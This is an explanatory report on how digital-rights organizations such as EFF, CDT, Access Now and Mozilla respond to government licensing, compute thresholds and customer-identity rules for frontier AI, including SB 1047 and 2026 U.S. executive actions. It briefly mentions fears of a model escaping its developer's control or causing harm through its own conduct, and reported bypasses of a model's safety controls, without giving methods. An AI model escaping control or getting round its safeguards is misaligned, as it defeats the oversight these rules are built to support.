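# Digital-rights organizations on licensing, compute thresholds and customer-identity rules for frontier AI

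## Which rules are at issue, and who are the digital-rights organizations?

Digital-rights organizations are nonprofits that defend civil liberties such as privacy and free expression in digital technology. Among the best known are the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and Access Now. They became known for their work on government surveillance, online censorship and encryption. Since 2023 they have also dealt with rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Legislators in the United States and Europe have drafted such rules because they fear that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape its developer's control. The rules differ considerably in what they require and whom they cover, and a group that rejects one may accept another.

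### The rules

A government license is official permission that a developer must have before it can lawfully train or release a model. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed one in September 2023. Their plan was a framework for later legislation, with an independent oversight body to run the licensing, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Only license holders could have worked on language models in the class of OpenAI's GPT-4. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) explained that, to get a license, a company would have to test its models for potential harm before deployment, disclose what went wrong after launch and allow audits.

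A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and counts the total number of steps, not their speed. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, and includes the computation used in later fine-tuning. Drafters often add a financial test. Under the House bill, a developer above the threshold would have to publish a safety framework only if, over three years, it also took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise these figures by regulation but does not give it the power to lower them. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, for its heaviest duties.

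A know-your-customer (KYC) rule, an idea borrowed from banking, requires a provider to verify and record who its customers are. For AI, the providers are companies that sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning they rent out computing power, storage and networking on which customers run their own software. The rule therefore burdens the cloud company first and then everyone who rents from it, whether or not they train AI models. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers of American cloud providers. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have placed a similar duty on operators of large computing clusters.

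The remaining kind of rule is a frontier-model law that requires safety plans or disclosure. The standard example is California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), sets out the law's main duties. Developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also protect whistleblowers and disclose whether they used outside evaluators, though they need not hire any. A developer that publishes its plan and follows it can release a model without the state's approval.

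In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in the U.S. Senate. The bill combined licensing, compute thresholds and customer-identity rules.

- A threshold of 10^26 operations picks out the covered models, provided that they are general-purpose or built for fields such as biology or cyber operations.
- Cloud providers and sellers of advanced chips collect each foreign customer's name, internet address where applicable, place of use and beneficial owner. They retain the records and report customers who might pose a national security risk.
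- Developers test their models against federal standards, secure them against theft and report on both.
- Before release, the developer sends its test results to a new office in the Commerce Department, which may open a review of up to 90 days and may then prohibit deployment.

Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison, and the definition of deployment included open-source release. The office's power was still closer to a veto than a license. Developers would not have needed a certificate, and the office could have stopped a deployment only by finding and explaining a reason, which the developer could then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The sponsors promised a "presumption of approval" in their summary, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan. The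 distinction matters legally, but it would have mattered less to a company waiting out the 90 days. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the bill as defunct in its entry *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*.

Governments can also get some of the effect of a license without passing a law. In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to models before release. According to CSIS, the government issued an export control directive on June 12 that cut off non-U.S. citizens from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Critics call a system "de facto licensing" when it is voluntary on paper but a developer cannot safely release a model without official consent.

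The word "license" can also be confusing. The licenses in the House bill would go to the outside organizations that assess the largest developers, not to the developers. When digital-rights groups write about AI and licensing, they often mean copyright licenses, which rights holders sell to allow their works to be used as training data. A search for "EFF" and "AI licensing" therefore turns up plenty of material unrelated to whether the state should approve models.

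### The organizations

EFF was founded in 1990 and is based in San Francisco. It describes its work as defending user privacy, free expression and innovation through lawsuits, policy analysis, activism and its own software. EFF's *2025 Annual Report* lists 46 amicus briefs (arguments that an outsider to a case submits to the court) and members in 89 countries. EFF calls itself donor-funded. In the report, it thanks the Ford and Sloan foundations, among others, and four companies that don't train frontier models: Fastly, DuckDuckGo, Corellium and No Starch Press.

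CDT is more of a Washington institution. It began in 1994, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Center for Democracy and Technology*, and also has an office in Brussels. Its profile on the nonprofit directory Idealist, *The Center for Democracy and Technology*, lists among its activities legislation, agency rulemakings, litigation, and building consensus between public-interest groups and the private sector. EFF's account of itself doesn't include that kind of consensus-building, which helps explain why the two groups can share a worry and still write very different letters about it.

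CDT also takes far more money from the companies these rules would govern. According to CDT's *Financials*, corporations supplied 24 percent of its $10.5 million U.S. income in 2024, and foundations supplied 56 percent. Google and Meta each gave at least $500,000, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft at least $100,000, OpenAI at least $50,000 and Anthropic at least $10,000. CDT states that donors have no influence over its projects or priorities. The donor list can't confirm that, but it also doesn't show that the companies share one position. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, as CSIS notes, so a CDT objection to licensing would not have served every company on the list.

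Access Now grew out of the 2009 Iranian election, when a team of technologists helped people get back online after the government blocked access. According to its own profile, it has more than 130 staff across five continents and registered offices in Belgium, Costa Rica and the United States. It runs a round-the-clock security helpline for activists and journalists and organizes RightsCon, a large annual conference on technology and human rights. Much of its work concerns people whose own governments threaten them, and American model legislation is far from its main focus.

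Most of the money comes from foundations and development agencies. Access Now's *Funding* lists $2.7 million from the Swedish aid agency Sida in February 2025, some of it to pass on to others, and $1.2 million from Denmark's foreign ministry a year later. It also lists corporate contributions, including $300,000 from Meta for the helpline in March 2025 and $275,000 from Apple that July. Access Now refuses funding that may influence its policy positions. In *Our Funding, Transparency, and a Pathway to Sustainability*, it adds that much of its corporate money sponsors RightsCon and other events rather than its programs.

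Several other groups come up less often. Mozilla, the foundation and company behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open-source software but also sells products, so it is only partly a nonprofit advocate. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) litigates over all kinds of constitutional rights, and technology is one of its areas of work. The Open Technology Institute is the technology-policy program of New America, a Washington think tank. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), also founded in 1994, focuses mainly on privacy and has "no clients, no customers, and no shareholders", according to its *About Us* page. European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network of European groups. One founding member, the Dutch organization Bits of Freedom, accepts no money from governments or Big Tech, according to its *Annual report 2025*. Access Now introduced itself as a member in EDRi's *Member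 in the Spotlight* (2016), so statements from EDRi and Access Now may not be independent.

Other groups in these debates sometimes reach the same conclusions as digital-rights organizations. Trade associations such as TechNet and Chamber of Progress, both small donors to CDT, represent companies and oppose rules that cost their members too much. Free-market think tanks start from a general suspicion of regulation, and AI-safety groups start from the danger of the models. One AI-safety group, the Center for AI Policy, welcomed the Romney bill in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* as the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier systems. A trade association might oppose identity checks on cloud customers because of the paperwork, while a privacy group might oppose them because of the records they create. If the drafters made the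 checks cheap but kept the records, only the trade association would drop its objection.

### How a group states a position

How strongly a document shows an organization's position depends partly on its form. A letter to a legislator or committee about a numbered bill is strong evidence because it commits the organization to a view of a specific text on a known date. In California, such letters are often labeled "support if amended", which means the organization does not yet support the bill but would if legislators made the changes it lists. Those changes show its objections more clearly than "oppose" alone would.

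A letter about a bill may not describe the final law, because legislators can amend the bill after the letter is written. According to CSIS, legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. A letter from that August therefore addresses a different version of the bill from the one Newsom signed.

Rulemaking comments tend to be the most detailed documents. When a federal agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may file a comment, and the agency must answer the significant points or risk losing in court. Groups therefore have a reason to address the rule clause by clause and cite statutes. Amicus briefs are just as careful but narrower, because they cover only what the law permits. A group that signs a brief against a statute on free-speech grounds might still welcome a better-drafted statute with the same aim.

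Blog posts come out faster than formal filings and are plainer. They often give an organization's real reasons when a filing does not, but a post under one staff member's name may go further than the organization's settled view, and few posts keep up with amendments. A signature on a coalition letter is the weakest evidence. It shows that a group found the text acceptable, but dozens of organizations may have negotiated the wording, and each may have signed because of a different paragraph.

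An organization's silence on a rule is not evidence that it supports or opposes the rule. These organizations are small compared with the companies they argue with, and one that sent no letter may have approved of the rule, been indifferent to it, or lacked the time to write.

### The grounds of objection

The surveillance objection applies when a rule makes somebody collect information about people who aren't suspected of anything. The Romney bill, for example, would have had cloud providers collect and keep customers' names, internet addresses and ownership details, and report customers who looked risky. The bill included privacy protections in the same list of standards, but whether such protections are enough depends largely on who can get access to the records later.

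The speech objection treats software, and the publication of a model, as expression. If that is right, requiring developers to ask permission first resembles requiring authors to clear their books with a censor, which American courts almost never allow. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to run or modify, because releasing them looks most like publishing. It is much weaker against a rule that only requires a company to describe its safety testing, although compelled disclosure raises speech questions of its own.

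The incumbency objection is that a rule's costs protect large, established companies from smaller rivals. EFF warns that the computing resources AI requires could leave its future "in the hands of a few large corporations", and that licensing agreements for copyrighted training data raise barriers to smaller innovators. This is good evidence that EFF worries about concentration, but it doesn't show EFF's view on government licenses. Legislators have considered the same concern. The Romney bill opened with a declaration that new requirements should not bar new entrants, and SB 53 and the House bill include revenue tests meant to spare small firms.

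Another complaint is that laws against catastrophic risk leave out harms AI already causes, such as discrimination in hiring or wrongful arrests after a faulty face match, and draw attention away from them. The drafting gives this complaint some support. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it threatens more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The Romney bill went further and forbade the new office to require testing for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. European rules are broader and cover violations of fundamental rights. The complaint is more about a legislature's priorities than about any clause, so a group can hold it and still support a frontier-model law, provided that it also gets a law on existing harms.

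## Do they oppose a government license for frontier models?

EFF has opposed a government license for frontier models since 2023. Mozilla warned against a restrictive license that same year, and CDT expressed serious concern about a mandatory one in 2026. But a group can oppose a license and still want the government to examine a model before release, and CDT welcomed voluntary testing. Much of the criticism of the Trump administration's actions in the summer of 2026 is also about officials acting in secret and at their own discretion, rather than licensing itself.

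### The proposals of 2023

The idea of licensing frontier models came from industry as well as from legislators. On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the country needed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Wheeler 2023). The agency could also revoke licenses, but Altman wanted companies and open-source projects to remain free to develop models below a capability threshold. In September, Microsoft's Brad Smith called licensing "indispensable" in high-risk scenarios and compared it to a driver's license, according to Quartz.

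The Blumenthal-Hawley framework appeared that same month. Licensing was the first of its five pillars, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) explained that companies would have had to register if their models were used in high-risk situations, as well as if they had frontier models. AGORA's database entry, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), lists the framework as a proposal that never became law.

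Some advocacy groups wanted a license. The youth movement Encode Justice and the AI-safety group Future of Life Institute (2023) jointly argued that licensing could address both present harms and future catastrophes. Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group, called for a new federal agency to regulate AI. Such an agency would not have to issue licenses, but EFF objected specifically to one that would.

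EFF's *Framework for Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a short paper for Congress, warned that an AI commission with licensing power "would likely relegate the development of AI to Big Tech". EFF wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as automated decisions about jobs, housing and criminal justice, not the technology itself. It also rejected the licensing proposals' premise that regulation was needed to avoid catastrophe.

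EFF made two arguments against licensing in a longer post from the same year. The first was that large companies can easily meet the burden of a government license, while independent open-source developers might find it prohibitive. The second was that people would not tolerate a law that let the government control access to printing presses, so they should worry about any central authority with that power over generative AI. Exempting small developers could at least partly answer the first argument, but not the second, because the state would still decide which of the largest models the public may use.

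EFF's doubts about catastrophe have held up less well. In the same post, it told legislators to ask whether a harm was documented or still speculative. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities, so the risk of cyberattacks is no longer speculative, as it was in 2023. EFF could concede this and still oppose licensing, but it would then have to explain why laws on the use of AI are enough.

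Like EFF, Mozilla opposed licensing, but it disagreed with much of EFF's reasoning. Mozilla Foundation president Surman (2023) told senators in *Written Submission* that a "restrictive licensing regime" would make a few dominant companies the gatekeepers of AI, and cited Altman's testimony in the same passage. He still wanted binding rules, including for open-source developers. He was skeptical of proposals to regulate only the companies that deploy AI, because some faults enter a model during its development. EFF's approach of regulating uses rather than the technology would largely leave deployers to deal with those faults.

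CDT spoke at the same series of Senate forums and took no position on licensing in its two written statements. Its president, Givens (2023), asked in *Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens* for audits that would not let companies certify themselves against vague standards. She also asked for laws on specific high-risk uses, including the biosecurity and national security risks of frontier models. Two weeks later, CDT's vice president of policy, Jain (2023), focused on privacy and liability for harm in *Statement of Samir Jain*. Both spoke after Blumenthal and Hawley had published their framework, but the forums had set topics, innovation for Givens and privacy and liability for Jain, so the omission is weak evidence of what CDT thought of a license. None of these statements comes from Access Now, and its position cannot be inferred from EFF's.

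### The "licensing schemes" in EFF's 2025 comments

In March 2025 EFF filed comments on the Trump administration's forthcoming AI Action Plan. In its summary of those comments, EFF urged the government not to "entrench the biggest companies and gatekeepers with AI licensing schemes". Read alone, that sounds like opposition to government licenses for AI models.

The rest of the text is about copyright. Before turning to licensing, EFF discusses two bills, NO FAKES and NO AI Fraud, which it accuses of expanding copyright law to favor large corporations. It then writes that licensing schemes reserve AI development for "the highest bidders" and calls them an "intrusion on fair use", the legal doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. The reference to bidders fits copyright licensing, because developers bid for the right to train on material such as a newspaper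 archive, but a safety regulator would have nothing to auction. EFF also complains that the licenses fail the creators they are meant to protect, which makes sense only if the licenses cover creators' work.

The comments neither repeat nor withdraw EFF's objection to government licenses. The two kinds of license are easy to confuse because EFF referred in 2025 to its own 2023 warnings, and its 2023 post criticized both kinds a few paragraphs apart. The 2023 texts are the right source for EFF's position on government licenses. On its current AI page, EFF still holds to the principle behind them, that regulation should focus on who uses AI, with what products and how.

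### From voluntary review to withdrawn models

The federal government began considering reviews of AI models before their release in the spring of 2026, after the Mythos announcement. The original proposal gave the government 90 days with a model, but the White House cut that to 30, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review based on models' hacking ability, without a compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", whom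 they choose with the government. Fenwick notes that the public may wait longer than a month, since public release usually comes after the partner stage.

In section 3(c) of the order, Trump disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to "this section", a limit that became important ten days later. Section 5 preserves whatever powers federal agencies hold under other laws, including export control.

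On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes Anthropic's response that it had to disable both models for all customers to ensure compliance.

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the most likely basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs an export license. Commerce regularly sends such letters about chips bound for China, but it had never used one this broadly. An essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that the letter imposed a license requirement on the two models by name and questions whether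 export law covers them at all. An export license is permission to supply foreigners, which differs from permission to release a model, but the difference mattered little here because Anthropic shut the models off for Americans too.

Anthropic and the White House disagree about what led to the order. Officials were concerned about reported ways to bypass the models' safety controls. Anthropic described these bypasses as minor and said they were common to other models. One official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic instead describes a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details, according to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the directive and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026)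 reported.

About two weeks after the order, Commerce exempted specific entities from the requirement, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Tech Policy Press. This eased the block on Mythos, but Fable remained unavailable. Both models returned on July 1.

In the meantime, OpenAI had changed its own launch at the government's request, releasing GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes both events.

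The White House finalized its voluntary framework in August without publishing it, and CBS News found it still unpublished on September 10. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework excludes open models, so the developers EFF and Mozilla worried about most in 2023 are not subject to this review. In mid-October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covered or who had access to it (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

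### Is it a license in practice?

Adam Conner wrote that article for Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication. He is also vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, and wrote its article on de facto licensing. The two publications therefore represent one analyst's view. Conner grants that no single step created a licensing regime and argues that the steps did so together:

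1. Officials decide by a classified test which models the system covers, and they help choose who gets early access.
2. In June, Commerce showed that it could force a developer to withdraw a model without publishing its reasons.
3. OpenAI then limited a launch at the government's request and went further only after officials agreed.
4. The framework is secret, so a developer cannot check in advance what would satisfy the government and has good reason to ask.

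The argument depends heavily on OpenAI's motives. The Center for American Progress is "certain" that the company took note of what had happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but the evidence is mainly the timing. OpenAI described the request as part of its ongoing engagement with the government, and a company with a powerful new model might have agreed without any threat. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cooperate, since the federal government is a significant customer for many AI developers.

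Other analysts read the order as a refusal to license. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, written before the June 12 directive, found that the administration had briefly considered licensing and was still reluctant to regulate. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, praised the explicit rejection of mandatory licensing. An article in Just Security noted that the White House had added language explicitly disclaiming a mandate. The article also conceded that drug approval is an imperfect model for reviewing AI, because a drug has a known formula, while an AI model behaves differently after fine-tuning or when connected to other systems. Later events can also fit the light-touch reading, since Commerce used a separate statute against one company and withdrew the restrictions within three weeks. The order itself contains no penalty for a developer that stays out of the review.

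These analysts are right about the text of the order. Conner calls the June directive a "stark contradiction" of the disclaimer, but the disclaimer never covered Commerce's export powers. His description of what happens in practice is more convincing, at least for closed American models, because a developer can't easily refuse a voluntary review when another office can pull its product. The clearest evidence against that description would be a developer that released a covered model without consulting anyone and faced no consequences.

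Opponents of regulation were also concerned about this outcome before the directive. On the day of the signing, ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) welcomed the rejection of mandatory licensing but warned of "a de facto gatekeeping regime". The trade association NetChoice feared that the framework would "not remain voluntary" under a future administration.

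### What the groups said about review before release

CDT's clearest statement on licensing came in its response to the executive order. Samir Jain, who had not addressed licensing in his 2023 testimony, credited the order with trying to avoid the "deeply concerning implications of a mandatory licensing regime". *June EO a 'Continuation' of White House Approach to AI, Lawyer Says* (Thompson, 2026) also quotes him as calling the testing and benchmarking programs important for cybersecurity and other risks. Jain added that the administration must not use the order to punish companies "for political or other arbitrary reasons". A search found no CDT statement on the June 12 directive, so it is unknown whether CDT considers it the kind of punishment Jain warned about.

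A month earlier, the administration's plan to test models before release had drawn nearly the opposite complaint from Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. It considered government oversight long overdue and the plan too narrow. In *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight*, it objected to a single laboratory checkpoint for models designated "frontier" and asked for audits, impact assessments, and data and privacy protections throughout development and use. It cited the government's own AI testing center, which had called monitoring after deployment crucial. It also objected that a proposed working group reportedly had seats only for government and industry, leaving out independent researchers, labor representatives and affected communities.

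The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute that works on civil liberties, called the action against Fable 5 "chaotic" and suggested that it might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI. This criticism concerns how officials used their power and leaves open whether they should have it. Four days before the directive, *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) had made a similar point, that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

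If Congress replaced all this with a public licensing law that had written standards, deadlines and a right of appeal, much of what Heath objects to would disappear. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. EFF has also made a constitutional argument against the June 12 directive, but its comparison with the printing press would still apply to a licensing law, because the state would control access even under a fair procedure. The force of Surman's warning about gatekeepers would depend on how many smaller developers the law covered. Data & Society would probably still find a check before release too narrow on its own. CDT's position is harder to predict because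 Jain did not explain which implications of a mandatory license concerned him.

Surveillance plays little part in these objections. Erin Prest, a privacy lawyer whom Thompson interviewed, pointed out that the order does not mention privacy, though she expected existing law to require privacy assessments when agencies use a company's AI tools. Data & Society asked for privacy protections to be added to testing, but did not oppose testing on privacy grounds. A license mostly requires information about a developer and its model, unlike an identity check on cloud customers.

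## What did they say about California's SB 1047?

EFF and Mozilla criticized SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 to prevent catastrophes involving frontier models. EFF wrote to legislators that March. Its formal position was "support if amended", but its requested amendment would have removed nearly all of the bill's rules for developers. Mozilla objected in August, mainly on behalf of open-source AI. Legislators amended the bill repeatedly between those dates, so some objections fit one version better than another.

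The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, 2024, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The law firm Foley & Lardner notes that he had concerns about which models it covered.

### What the bill required

In the March version, a covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. Before training such a model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for the April 2 hearing, explains that this meant reasonably ruling out a "hazardous capability", with a margin for safety. Such a capability would make it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with an unconventional weapon or $500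 million in damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered a model causing the same amount of damage through its own criminal conduct, and other threats of comparable severity.

Under the bill, a developer that made the determination had to certify it, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. A developer that couldn't make it could still train the model, but first had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. After training, the developer had to test the model and try again to make the determination. If it still couldn't, it could release the model with safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

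The table compares this version with the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| | March 20 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10^26 operations, or similar benchmark performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs; also large fine-tuned versions costing over $10 million |
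| Developer's main duty | A safety determination under penalty of perjury, or a set of safeguards | Reasonable care, a published safety protocol, yearly outside audits and a signed statement of compliance |
| Shutdown | Ability to halt the model, including copies and derivatives | Ability to halt training and any models the developer controls |
| Cloud customers | Operators of large clusters record identity, payment details and internet addresses, and keep records for seven years for the Division or the Attorney General | Much the same, but for the Attorney General only; operators may ask companies for corporate contact details instead of a person's |
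| Oversight | Frontier Model Division | An existing agency writes regulations, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models approves them |
| Penalties for developers | Up to 10 percent of development costs, excluding labor; 30 percent for later violations | Up to 10 or 30 percent of the cost of the training compute, and only after harm or an imminent threat |
| CalCompute | The state creates a public cloud computing cluster | A consortium plans one, if the Legislature provides money |

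Neither version required a government license. Wiener told legislators in June that developers would not need the government's permission to release a model, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the same in its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), but the amendments it proposed there came fairly close to a license. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. The final bill required a yearly audit instead.

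### EFF's letter

EFF (2024) addressed its letter of March 26 to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The online copy is on the website of Context Fund, which is not a neutral host and later signed the letter in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. However, official records confirm EFF's position. The Assembly committee listed EFF under "Support If Amended" in June, next to the local group Oakland Privacy, and an EFF representative repeated the position at the June 18 hearing. She spoke in the line of opponents, and the chair remarked, "Threw me off there, EFF." EFF's letter refers to a version amended on March 26, but BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists none from that date, so EFF was presumably writing about the March 20 text.

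The chair's surprise is understandable, because EFF asked legislators to amend the bill "to focus on the creation of CalCompute", which would have removed the safety determinations, shutdown duties and customer checks. EFF hoped that a public cluster could counter a market in which only large companies can afford to take part. It wanted California to fund the cluster fully, so that the cluster would not depend on the companies it was meant to compete with. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill's safety rules, gave the Senate committee a similar warning about private donations.

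Legislators did nearly the opposite of what EFF asked. They kept most of the duties on developers and reduced CalCompute to what the coalition letter called "a mere feasibility study".

Most of EFF's letter is about unclear drafting, and its criticisms were largely right. The bill counted a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" by a model as a safety incident without defining either part of that phrase. EFF also asked who would decide which other threats were of "comparable severity" to the listed ones, and by what measure. The Senate committee also called some of the language "arguably overly vague". The phrase about unsafe behavior was gone by June, but the final bill kept the comparable-severity clause without specifying who would judge severity or how.

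EFF agreed that developers should assess the risks of their systems, but it objected to criminal penalties for those whose safety determinations turned out to be wrong, which it saw as punishment for failing to predict the future. This misreads the bill, because the crime was perjury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that a perjury conviction in California requires a willful statement that the speaker knew to be false, so an honest mistake about a model would not qualify. The article was a reply to the startup investor Y Combinator and other critics, not to EFF, but it answers EFF's claim too. EFF also wrote as if every developer had to declare its model incapable of these harms. The Senate committee expected that most developers could not do that before training, which is why the bill offered them the other route.

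EFF had a better argument about the grace period. A developer that made a good-faith error stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. EFF objected that problems might not appear that quickly. This is plausible, since users often discover what a model can do only after its release. A developer that found its mistake later might have faced a civil penalty of up to $10 million on a model that had cost $100 million to develop. In August legislators removed the perjury provision, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). They also limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat.

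EFF also argued that developers can't control what people do with their models. It borrowed an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious link or attachment, which the model never processes, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. The example is a good one, but it has little to do with SB 1047, because people can write phishing emails without a frontier model and the March text covered only capabilities that made enormous harms significantly easier to cause. Detailed help with a biological weapon is a harder case for EFF, because a developer has more reason to refuse it whatever the user's stated purpose.

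EFF also feared that confusing rules would favor "those corporations with the most money". Brookings answers the general charge that the bill would burden small firms by pointing to the cost of the models it covered. That answer fits the final version, whose main duties applied only to developers who spent over $100 million on computing, or over $10 million on fine-tuning. It is less convincing for the version EFF read, which had no minimum cost and included a benchmark test that could have brought in cheaper models as training became more efficient. EFF did not mention this test, although it would have supported EFF's argument.

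The bill might also have affected small companies indirectly. At the June hearing, a witness from a San Diego weather-data company accepted that the bill would not cover the company's model, but worried that a larger model small companies had built their products on might be shut down because other people misused it.

EFF's complaint that long-term catastrophes draw attention away from present harms is hard to test. Representative Zoe Lofgren made a similar criticism, and Wiener replied that other bills dealt with many of those harms (Kohler, 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*). The Senate committee's list of pending legislation gives his reply some support, since it includes a bill on impact assessments for automated decision tools, the kind of law EFF favors. EFF did not name a bill that SB 1047 had pushed aside.

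In the letter, EFF also raised surveillance concerns, objecting that the bill did not make clear how the Frontier Model Division, the Attorney General or other law enforcement agencies could demand records from the customer checks. The checks applied only when someone used enough computing power to train a covered model, so they would have affected few people and mostly companies. But the records were detailed, covering payment sources, internet addresses and the time of each access.

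The bill's text supports EFF here. It required operators to provide records "upon request", and neither version of the customer-check section mentions a warrant or subpoena. The Assembly committee took "records of actions taken under this section" to include customers' details and access logs, though the phrase might mean only an operator's compliance paperwork. The later provision on corporate contact details would have kept some individuals' names out of the files, but it did not restrict the state's access to the remaining information.

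EFF's last objection was that cloud operators had to be able to shut down a customer's model, again without clear limits on who could demand it. The bill was somewhat clearer than EFF suggested. According to the Senate committee's summary, a court could order a full shutdown at the Attorney General's request, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The summary lists no such power for the Frontier Model Division. However, the March version described the operator's shutdown capability as being for emergencies, and the final version dropped that phrase.

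The public argument about a "kill switch" mostly concerned a different provision, the developer's duty to be able to shut down its own models. Stanford's Fei-Fei Li warned that this would destroy open-source AI, because developers lose control of a model once others have downloaded it. Brookings replies that the June amendments limited the duty to derivatives under the developer's control, though it concedes that the wording for original models stayed ambiguous until August. That is a fair answer to Li, but it doesn't address EFF's concern about cloud operators.

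In the letter, EFF did not object to the compute threshold or call the bill a license or a restriction on speech, although a year earlier it had compared government control of generative AI to control of printing presses. The closest it came was a warning about "troublesome government control over models" with lawful uses. EFF's last known statement on the bill is from the June hearing, before the largest amendments. Those amendments addressed its objection to criminal penalties, but they kept the customer-record requirements and removed most of CalCompute, the part EFF wanted to keep.

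### Mozilla's objections

On August 8, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote jointly to Wiener. EleutherAI is a research group that develops open models, and Hugging Face is a company that hosts them. Like EFF, they praised CalCompute. They said they supported effective AI regulation, but wanted responsibility divided between a model's developers and those who deploy it, according to what each can do to prevent harm.

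By then the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The three organizations called the definition open-ended because it said only that the phrase did not mean full or practical certainty. They compared AI developers to the maker of a word processor, who can't guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They added that trying to control users would seriously harm users' privacy. Legislators soon replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that Brookings notes has hundreds of years of legal precedent. The ransom note example has the same weakness as EFF's phishing email example, because both involve far less harm than the bill covered.

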